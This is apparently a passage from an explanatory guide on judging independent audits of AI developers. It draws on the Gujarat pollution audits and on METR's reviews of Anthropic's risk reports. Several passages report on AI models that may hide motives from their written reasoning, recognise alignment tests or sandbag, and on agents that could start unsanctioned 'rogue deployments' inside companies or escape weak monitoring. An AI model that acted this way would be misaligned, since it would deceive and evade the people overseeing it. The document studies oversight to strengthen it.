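Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. Those auditors didn't know this might happen. The figures in the first three rows of the table come from the researchers' statistical estimates for all pollutants together.

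| | Plant hired its own auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to backchecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Difference in points | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that were just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck readings for airborne particles that were just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

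"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors hired by the plants reported most particle readings in that range, which made a plant look compliant but not suspiciously clean. The backchecks found no such cluster, so it wasn't the result of plants cutting their pollution just enough to meet the limit.

These figures also show how much an auditor's pass lowered the chance of a violation. Where plants hired their own auditors, about 44% of readings actually broke the limit, and auditors passed at least 65% of those. If they also passed every legal reading, a pass had a likelihood ratio of 0.65 and lowered the chance of a violation from 44% to only 34%. Where the researchers assigned the auditor, the ratio was 0.14, and a pass lowered the chance from 38.5% to 8%. Both ratios are probably a little too low, because any legal readings that auditors wrongly failed would hide some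 of the false passes.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' readings under the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the assigned plants. The improvement therefore can't be explained by more honest firms volunteering for the new system. A reviewer shouldn't assume that an auditor who did good work for one client did equally good work for another on different terms.

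Honest reports also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The size of the reduction is uncertain because part of it comes from a few very dirty plants without assigned auditors. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

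Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. These estimates rest on strong assumptions, including one about how much damage the pollution does.

### Why nobody can say which part worked

Every plant in the treatment group got all four changes, so the experiment can't separate the effects of assignment, central payment, backchecks and accuracy pay. The sample was too small to test each one alone.

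Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Auditors who are paid more but not backchecked can keep the extra money without doing better work. If auditors are backchecked but the plants still choose them, a reputation for leniency will still win business. If they are randomly assigned but paid too little, they can't afford to do the work.

There are some clues about individual parts. The pollution that auditors reported at the assigned plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when accuracy pay began. This suggests the pay mattered, although something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that auditors working for their own clients became more accurate after an unexpected backcheck.

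In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors. An AI developer that copied only part of the package, for instance by accepting backchecks of an auditor it could still dismiss, couldn't count on the same results. Even the full package wouldn't stop a company from behaving well only on the day of the audit. Auditors under both systems arranged their visits in advance, so plants had time to turn on their pollution controls.

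### Evidence from finance and carbon offsets

Gujarat's auditors were mostly small firms that charged low fees, but large firms with reputations to protect can also yield to a client. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when it audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Carl Bass, an Andersen partner who advised on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and Andersen took Bass off its Enron work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, soon after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years.

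Enron's fees were well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the Houston partners who handled the account depended on it far more. A reviewer should therefore ask how much a client matters to the people who sign the report, as well as to their firm.

Bond ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, are better evidence of how payment affects judgment in general than a single scandal is. In the early 1970s the rating agency Moody's charged the companies that issued the bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974, when it began charging issuers too. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. They found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's on average before the switch, but rose afterward until the difference disappeared.

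S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where it had more reason to please the issuer. A general change in the economy wouldn't easily explain this, because it should have affected Moody's ratings too. But the comparison doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, and S&P might have learned more about companies once they were its customers. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who later compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

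Auditors can favor a client without meaning to. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, gave participants information about a company that was for sale. Some acted as the seller's auditor and others as the buyer's. Those acting for the seller valued the company more highly, even when the researchers asked for their private opinion and rewarded accuracy. They apparently believed their biased estimates.

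Professional training doesn't seem to stop auditors from favoring the company that hired them. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which professional auditors judging ambiguous cases were about 30% more likely to find the accounts acceptable if they imagined that the company had hired them. The real effect could be larger, because the client was imaginary, or smaller, because the auditors had no reputation at stake.

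Penalties work best on people who know they are doing something wrong. Gujarat's auditors must have known it was wrong to invent a reading. But an AI auditor deciding whether an odd transcript shows deception or just confusion can lean toward the client's view in good faith, and a larger fine won't necessarily change that. This is a reason to change who chooses the auditor, not just to increase the penalties for bad audits.

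The carbon offset market also leaves much to judgment. The owner of a project, such as a protected forest, sells credits for the emissions it says the project has prevented. The owner chooses and pays an auditor, who must approve the claim before the credits can be sold. Coglianese and Giles (2025) argue in *Auditors Can't Save Carbon Offsets* that these auditors have approved projects with greatly overstated benefits, and that the market's problems are too deep for auditing to fix.

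The number of carbon credits depends on how many trees people would have cut down without the project, which nobody can observe. AI auditors have a similar problem when they judge whether a model would help an attacker who has not yet appeared. A second auditor who accepts the same doubtful assumption will reach the same answer, even if someone else pays.

### The case for trusting auditors anyway

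An auditor who approves everything eventually becomes useless to clients, because nobody believes the reports. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed in 2002 after it was convicted of obstructing justice in the Enron investigation. The US Supreme Court later overturned the conviction.

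An auditor has more reason to be honest when a false report is more likely to be exposed. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $2 million a year from an AI developer and hopes to renew the contract for four more years. It thinks an honest, harsh report would lower the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%, which would cost it $3.2 million in profit on average. If a false report has a 5% chance of being exposed, exposure would have to cost the firm more than $64 million for lying to lose money on average. If backchecks raised that chance to 50%, the threshold would fall to $6.4 million.

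In AI safety, the chance that a poor audit is exposed may be low. A model with a rare but serious flaw could be on sale for months before anyone noticed, and by then the developer might have replaced it. Concern for reputation probably does more to make auditors look for common faults, which customers would soon discover.

Studies of fees and audit quality give mixed results. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that US companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors showed more signs of manipulating their earnings. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) found that this result depended on how researchers measured manipulation. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between non-audit fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a company might fail.

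In all these studies, the audited companies paid their auditors. The results suggest that consulting fees may do little additional harm, but they can't show that it is harmless for a company to pay its own auditor. The bond ratings and the Gujarat experiment are better evidence on that point because the payer changed in both cases.

After Enron, the United States limited the other services that auditors could sell to their audit clients. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. Gujarat already had a three-year limit on auditing the same plant, but auditors still needed the next plant to hire them, and false reports were common.

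### How AI evaluators are funded

Developers pay only some of the organizations that test their models. Taxpayers fund government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. METR relies mainly on donations and has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Commercial companies such as Irregular, a security firm, sell their services to developers. Readers often can't tell which of these arrangements applied to a report. Staufer and colleagues scored evaluation reports for their Audit Cards paper and found that how the developer chose and paid the auditors was among the worst-documented topics.

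A charity whose donors worry about AI may raise money more easily after it finds something alarming than after it finds nothing. A bias toward alarming findings is less troubling for a reader worried about false passes, but it could still cause unnecessary delays or false alarms that people learn to ignore.

An evaluator can also depend on a developer without taking its money. Most outside testers see a new model before release only because the developer lets them. For a small organization, early access may attract staff and donors, so losing it could hurt more than losing a contract. The developer can apply pressure without threatening anyone, by sending its next model to a friendlier tester or by giving it to the same evaluator a week later and with less information. Outsiders would have trouble distinguishing this from ordinary scheduling.

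This doesn't always keep evaluators quiet. The AI Security Institute published its account of Claude Mythos 5 attacking a real software project, and Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 when it didn't have enough time. But a developer would find it awkward to shut out a government institute, and declining to reach a conclusion is easier than publishing a damaging one. Readers also can't tell how many reports evaluators have softened.

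A developer could reduce the pressure by promising an evaluator access to its next several models, with a minimum testing period, whatever the evaluator publishes about the first. The evaluator would then have much less to lose by being blunt.

### Who else could pay

An insurer that has agreed to cover the harm a model causes will lose money if an audit misses a danger. It could choose the auditor itself and set the premium according to the result. But every policy has a limit. If the limit is $500 million, a $50 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $500 million accident, so it has little financial reason to check whether the model could cause the larger one. It also has little reason to look for harms that nobody could sue over. Insurers also compete for customers, and one with lenient audits might attract the developers that most need close scrutiny.

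A levy would come closest to the Gujarat experiment. Large developers would all pay into a fund, and a public body would assign the auditors and pay them at fixed rates. No developer could then reward an auditor for a favorable report or dismiss one for a critical report.

This would be harder to arrange in AI than in Gujarat, which had dozens of certified audit firms that all measured the same pollutants and filled in a standard form. Far fewer organizations can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and some of them also work for developers. If only two are qualified, drawing lots between them achieves little. An auditor also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about a client is expensive, but longer assignments give the two sides more time to become friendly.

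Developers could reasonably object to giving their secrets to an auditor they didn't choose, who might work for a competitor next year. Rules against such moves would help, but they would also reduce the number of available auditors. Setting the fee is difficult too, because auditors will do less thorough work if it is too low, and there is no market price for work that few people have done.

A levy also doesn't remove the industry's collective influence. The US Food and Drug Administration has collected fees from drug companies since 1992. A company can't pick its own reviewers, but the industry regularly negotiates review times with the agency. If a handful of AI developers supplied most of an audit fund, they could jointly press for faster or narrower audits.

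Governments could instead do the audits themselves with tax money. The main obstacles are paying enough to attract specialists and getting the legal power to demand access. A government may also want its own country's companies to succeed. Public inspection can also fail. Gujarat's High Court introduced private auditors in 1996 because state inspections weren't enforcing the pollution limits.

A developer could make a smaller change without a new law by paying three years of fees in advance to a third party, letting the third party choose the auditor, and giving up the right to end the contract early. The developer would lose some control but not spend much more money. A weaker option is to have independent board members hire the auditor. US law has required this for the financial audits of listed companies since the Enron scandal, but the company still pays the auditor.

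### The White House accord

The six companies that have promised to hire auditors by the end of December will be choosing their own. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.)

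According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the accord has four points. Companies are to adopt controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to keep models from breaking into computer systems, have outsiders assess the controls, and have an independent board committee review progress reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the government announced no means of enforcing it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

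The accord itself set no dates. The companies agreed on these in early December, and Stan lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
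| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check whether the company is keeping its promises |

The commitments remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The list doesn't name any auditors or include a rule for choosing them.

The order of the deadlines could lead auditors to judge their own work. Companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have any standards for the auditors to check, so a company might ask its new auditor to help write those standards. The auditor would then find it awkward to report a few months later that they were too weak.

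In the Fortune article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) criticizes the accord for not defining who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep the promise with either a rigorous audit or a superficial one. The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so Desai would probably benefit from rules that favored accredited firms. But the criticism doesn't depend on Desai's motives, and the December list doesn't address it.

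Desai's proposed remedies are less convincing. They include minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and outside review of the auditors' work. All of these would help readers, but none changes who chooses or pays the auditor. Gujarat required qualifications and certificates too. Disclosure lets a customer discount a report, but the auditor still has the same reason to please the client.

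Letting companies begin this way has some advantages. They can hire an auditor within weeks, whereas a levy or a public pool could take years to set up, and an imperfect audit may still find problems that the company's own staff missed. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". But a law may be a long way off. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from June, has a section on independent verification, but Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation and that Congress is deadlocked.

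For now, a regulator, insurer or customer can put some questions to the companies as they announce their auditors:

- How many firms did the company approach, and did any of them raise concerns or turn down the work?
- Did managers choose the auditor, or did the independent board committee?
- What share of the auditor's income comes from this company, and what share for the team doing the audit?
- Has the auditor also advised the company on the controls it will be checking?
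- Can the company end the contract early, or withhold its next model, after a bad report?

The first question is the easiest to overlook because a report normally names only one auditor. If the company talked informally with three firms and hired the one that seemed most lenient, the answer could double the likelihood ratio of an approval, as in the three-auditor example. The last question matters even if the auditor is a charity that works for free.

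## Check what the auditor was allowed to see and publish

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment it published in November 2026. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers of an audit therefore need to know what the auditors examined, what they could see, how long they had, who could change the plan and who made the final decision on what they published. These details are often in an appendix or a footnote.

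### One model or the whole company

An audit can cover one model, one risk or a whole company, and a true finding about one part can mislead people about the whole. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for examining one component in isolation and treating the result as settling how risky the whole system or organization is.

Suppose auditors correctly report that a developer's monitoring software catches 95% of staged misbehavior by AI agents. If only 60% of the company's agents run under that software, and all agents are equally likely to misbehave, the company catches about 57% of the misbehavior. A customer who took 95% as the rate for the whole company would be badly wrong, even though the auditors made no mistake. Monitoring is a weak spot in practice. In October 2026, METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

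Testing each model just before release also misses what companies do with unreleased models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the companies instead. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

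The finding applied to one month, and METR expected the danger to grow substantially in the months that followed. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit conclusion state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions no longer apply. Otherwise, a company can keep citing an audit long after changing the model or the software around it.

### What the auditors could see

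*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it and the time allowed. With black-box access, evaluators can only send queries and read the output, which sometimes includes the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to different words. White-box access gives evaluators full access to the internals and lets them train the model further.

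Documents and conversations with staff can matter as much as any of these, so the table includes them too.

| What the auditors could use | What it helps them find | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public product only | Problems that any customer might run into | Abilities that safeguards hide, and anything in time to affect the release |
| Queries before release | Jailbreaks and dangerous abilities | Whether a model that did badly was unable or unwilling |
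| The model's written reasoning | Refusals and motives that the model spells out | Motives that it doesn't spell out |
| A version without safeguards | Something closer to the model's full ability | How well the released safeguards work |
| The internals, with permission to train the model | Abilities and weaknesses that queries don't bring out | How the company uses and monitors the model |
| Internal documents and test results | Public claims that the company's own evidence doesn't support | Documents that nobody showed them |
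| Staff interviews | Contradictions with the company's written answers | Whatever the interviewees don't know or won't say |

Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which they think might suit a minor update. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a significant jump in ability. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for the largest jumps or when the release decision depends on the result.

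The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to three phrases in the code, and they read "best practice" as AL1, the lowest of the three. A developer that says it followed best practice may therefore have given the auditor only that level of access.

Deep access is also of little use without enough time to use it. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can build tests for the particular model, fix the ones that don't work and run them again. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to choose their own measures and adjust the scope as problems emerge, because auditors who can only check a company's chosen methods won't find risks those methods don't cover.

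### How sure an audit can be

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. They are easy to confuse with the access levels, but they depend on both access and how far the auditors had to take the company's word. The second column of the table summarizes their definitions, and the other two give the implications.

| Level | What the auditors do | What they can detect | What could get past them |
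|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company, mainly about one system | Weak arguments, and dangerous behavior that shows up in their own tests | False or incomplete information, and problems elsewhere in the company |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company | Claims that internal records contradict, and risks from internal use | A serious effort to deceive them |
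| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted across the company's systems and processes | Many false statements that would survive an AAL-2 audit | Some significant deception |
| AAL-4 | Gather enough evidence to rule out significant deception | Significant deception by the company | Dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all developers of the most advanced AI. They think companies with the most capable models should reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, so a reader should assume that a new audit is at AAL-1 unless the auditors describe a higher level.

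Higher levels take more work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's autumn project at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people just over eleven weeks. That is about 28 person-weeks for one question about one company, not counting the time of the Anthropic staff who helped.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has a 2025 standard called AEF-1. According to Charnock and colleagues, it sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, including that evaluators must have enough technical access to assess the particular characteristics they are testing. This is sensible because different claims require different access. Queries may be enough to test whether a model refuses harmful requests, but supporting a claim that it isn't sandbagging may require permission to train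 it. However, Charnock and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't describe concretely when each kind of access is necessary. An evaluator that claims to have followed AEF-1 still needs to explain what access it had and why that was enough.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, takes a more cautious position. It regards outside assessments as a complement to a developer's internal safety work and not a replacement for it, and it says that developers may choose when to bring in assessors and how deep they go. It lists three purposes:

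- Confirmation means checking the developer's own tests and reasoning, for example by rerunning the tests.
- Robustness means testing the same safety claims with methods the outsiders choose themselves.
- Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff it lacks.

A company can describe all three as work with independent experts, but a biologist who helps write a company's weapons test is not an independent check on that test.

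The Forum acknowledges what each method misses. Assessors who only review a test's design won't notice if someone ran it incorrectly. Those who review documents learn how a safeguard is supposed to work, which may differ from how it works under attack.

The Forum's advice that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary" is more questionable. This is a normal security precaution, but it relies on someone knowing in advance what is necessary. METR's first full review of an Anthropic risk report contains an example of why that is difficult.

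### The 2025 sabotage review

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what the reviewers could see: the report's complete text, a critique by an internal Anthropic team and sample data from the company's alignment tests. The reviewers also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm.

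One assumption concerned the models' written reasoning. If training penalizes a model for writing down bad motives, the model may learn to leave them out, which makes its reasoning poor evidence of its actual motives. Anthropic first said its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer was apparently an honest mistake, but a reviewer allowed to see only a completed checklist would never have learned of it.

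METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from these models was low. It still had three significant criticisms, including that the models might have recognized Anthropic's alignment tests more often than the company allowed for, but it didn't think any of them changed the conclusion.

METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had gone into each model. It also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, to check whether their accounts matched those answers. By publication it had done only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in five of the relevant employees knew that an answer was wrong and would say so, a single randomly chosen interviewee would fail to reveal it 80% of the time, and ten would all fail to reveal it about 11% of the time. Anthropic had also asked for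 volunteers, who may differ from other employees.

Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication because the two organizations had a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic made no changes. METR understood the purpose of the review as preventing leaks, not approving its conclusions, and says the review didn't lead it to alter its conclusions or tone.

Readers of the review can conclude that a competent outside group saw the full argument and found it persuasive on the whole, but not that everything Anthropic told METR was true. A company set on deceiving the reviewers might well have succeeded. The review also didn't cover other dangers, such as whether the models could help a novice make a biological weapon, so a headline saying that METR had found Opus 4 to be low-risk would generalize beyond what METR reviewed.

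The published documents also make Anthropic's unaided work look better than it was. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had improved the report in response. That is good for safety, but a reader would learn more from the first draft about how reliable the company's reports are without a reviewer.

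### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR handled this better the next spring, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about the danger of AI automating research and development (METR, 2026). It published one version of its review on the report as first issued and another that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that people read the original.

In its original review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, because few people took part, the questions were too coarse and people find it hard to judge such things accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

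METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. So the statement "METR agrees that the risk is very low" is accurate, but Anthropic's analysis contributed little to that agreement.

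METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also shows why a document without redactions isn't necessarily complete. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on specific redactions in this report. But the report relied substantially on unpublished material, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out. Readers can see where text has been blacked out, but nothing marks the evidence that a company summarizes in a sentence or never mentions.

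### Who could stop publication

For the *Frontier Risk Report*, the four companies had no right to approve the final text. METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements, some of which required it to submit reports for approval. But each company could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information. If one had done so, readers would not have known that it had taken part.

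Silent exits can make an industry look safer than it is. For example, if 20% of participating companies have a serious problem, and half of them withdraw along with 5% of the others, about 12% of the remaining companies will have the problem. METR doesn't say whether any company left, and an agreement that lets companies leave silently would make it hard for METR to disclose this.

Companies could also redact or anonymize their own information. METR mentioned these changes only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, so it removed some interesting supporting details without marking the omissions. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response.

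METR discloses that it needs good relations with the companies and that this affected its judgment. It objected to redactions only when it thought them fairly serious, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out claims it can't defend is good practice, but relevance is a matter of opinion, so readers should expect the published criticism to be milder than what the auditors thought. METR stands by its conclusions, and few auditors are this open about the pressures on them.

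### The November 2026 assessment

METR had much deeper access for its autumn project on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

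The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Possible explanations for the lower figure include that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low and that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

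Readers can examine those numbers, but METR relied more on evidence they can't see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

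The redactions alone are weak evidence that Anthropic was hiding something embarrassing, because a company with good news about its research speed would also want to keep the details from rivals. METR also published conclusions that Anthropic might have preferred to keep out of print, so the right to redact wasn't a veto. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the private case for its conclusions is stronger than the public one.

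That may be so, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another group might have interpreted the same evidence differently. Outsiders can therefore treat the estimate as a considered, well-informed opinion, but they can't check the reasoning behind it. This matters most for forecasts. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might slow further acceleration, so readers have little basis for judging how long the trend will last.

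METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear goal and a clear measure of success. Models could be improving more slowly at work that is harder to define or score. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarizes the estimate more broadly, as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year ago.

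### What the August report left out

METR's other finding that month is a much clearer example of what private access can reveal. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could compare this with the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

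The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the uncertainty was far larger than the 0.03 difference, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

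The comparison shows that the public wording was more reassuring than the private analysis justified. It doesn't establish that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, that the July models were dangerous, or that the company's other public statements have the same fault. But it is a reason to ask reviewers to compare the public and private versions every time.

### Why developers hold things back

Publishing everything would be a mistake. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons: some safety information would help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. In the November case, Anthropic added that publication could speed up its rivals. This reason deserves some weight even if you don't care about Anthropic's profits, because faster progress elsewhere could leave less time for safety work. But it is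 also very convenient, since almost any detail about a company's research might help a competitor.

Access carries risks even if nothing is published. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators who can train a model and study its safety filters will learn how to defeat those filters. A dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Even the word probabilities that grey-box access provides can reveal a model's size and design. People who work with several developers may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Supervising outsiders takes staff time as well.

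Attackers target evaluators too, so a developer that declines to send its model's weights to a small non-profit isn't necessarily trying to avoid scrutiny. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents that it considers near-misses. In March, attackers stole one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by accident. They failed, and METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

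Most of these concerns justify controlling access but not refusing it. Developers can let auditors study a model's internals through a restricted interface without handing over the weights. They can show documents in a secure room, record who opens each file, and issue accounts that expire automatically. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest admitting only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) says its own precautions include six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

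### A reviewer who reads the unredacted text

The most useful remedy for redactions is to have an outsider read the full document and report on what the company removed. Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions in the 2025 sabotage report on four points: what kind of information they covered, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

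METR found the redactions small and reasonable. It confirmed that Anthropic had marked every one where it occurred, so readers knew nothing was missing elsewhere. Of the redacted details, only those about computing power and the differences between models mattered to METR's assessment. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold these but asked for a public summary, which Anthropic added.

The same procedure can catch wrong labels. When METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, it examined five redactions, four of which Anthropic had labeled as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It thought the fifth, labeled as public safety, also concerned the company's own security. METR judged that disclosing each redaction would have had some downside for Anthropic and added little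 to the public's understanding of the risk, although it had a reservation about one.

These corrections are minor, but a company that expects someone to check its labels has less reason to use "security" as an excuse. The November arrangement added the auditor's right to disclose that the company made redactions and whether the findings depend on them. Every audit contract should include this right, because without it readers can't tell whether an argument is weak or had its strongest parts removed.

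A reviewer can assess redactions only in text that has been written, so METR's approval of the redactions in one report couldn't cover the evidence that Anthropic left out of another. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Mowshowitz endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could also cover documents that the company never offered to an auditor.

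All of these remedies require the public to trust someone else's interpretation of the evidence. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is a poor foundation for safety standards. An accountant can check a company's figures against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also don't make standardized claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. An auditor's verdict therefore relies heavily on judgment, which other researchers can't correct if they never see the evidence.

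The objection is strongest for disputed questions, such as the pace of research, and weaker when the auditor is confirming a plain fact, such as whether a safeguard was switched on. For disputed questions, a developer could let two groups with different views read the same unredacted file and write separate conclusions. If the groups disagreed, the public would at least learn that the hidden evidence doesn't settle the question.

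## Check whether anyone inspects the auditor

An inspector with the right to open an auditor's files can check some evidence that the public never sees. Financial regulators have the most experience with this. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, has inspected audit firms since 2003. Its inspections seem to have improved audits, but some auditors have focused on satisfying the inspector rather than on doing better audits.

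### How an audit becomes paperwork

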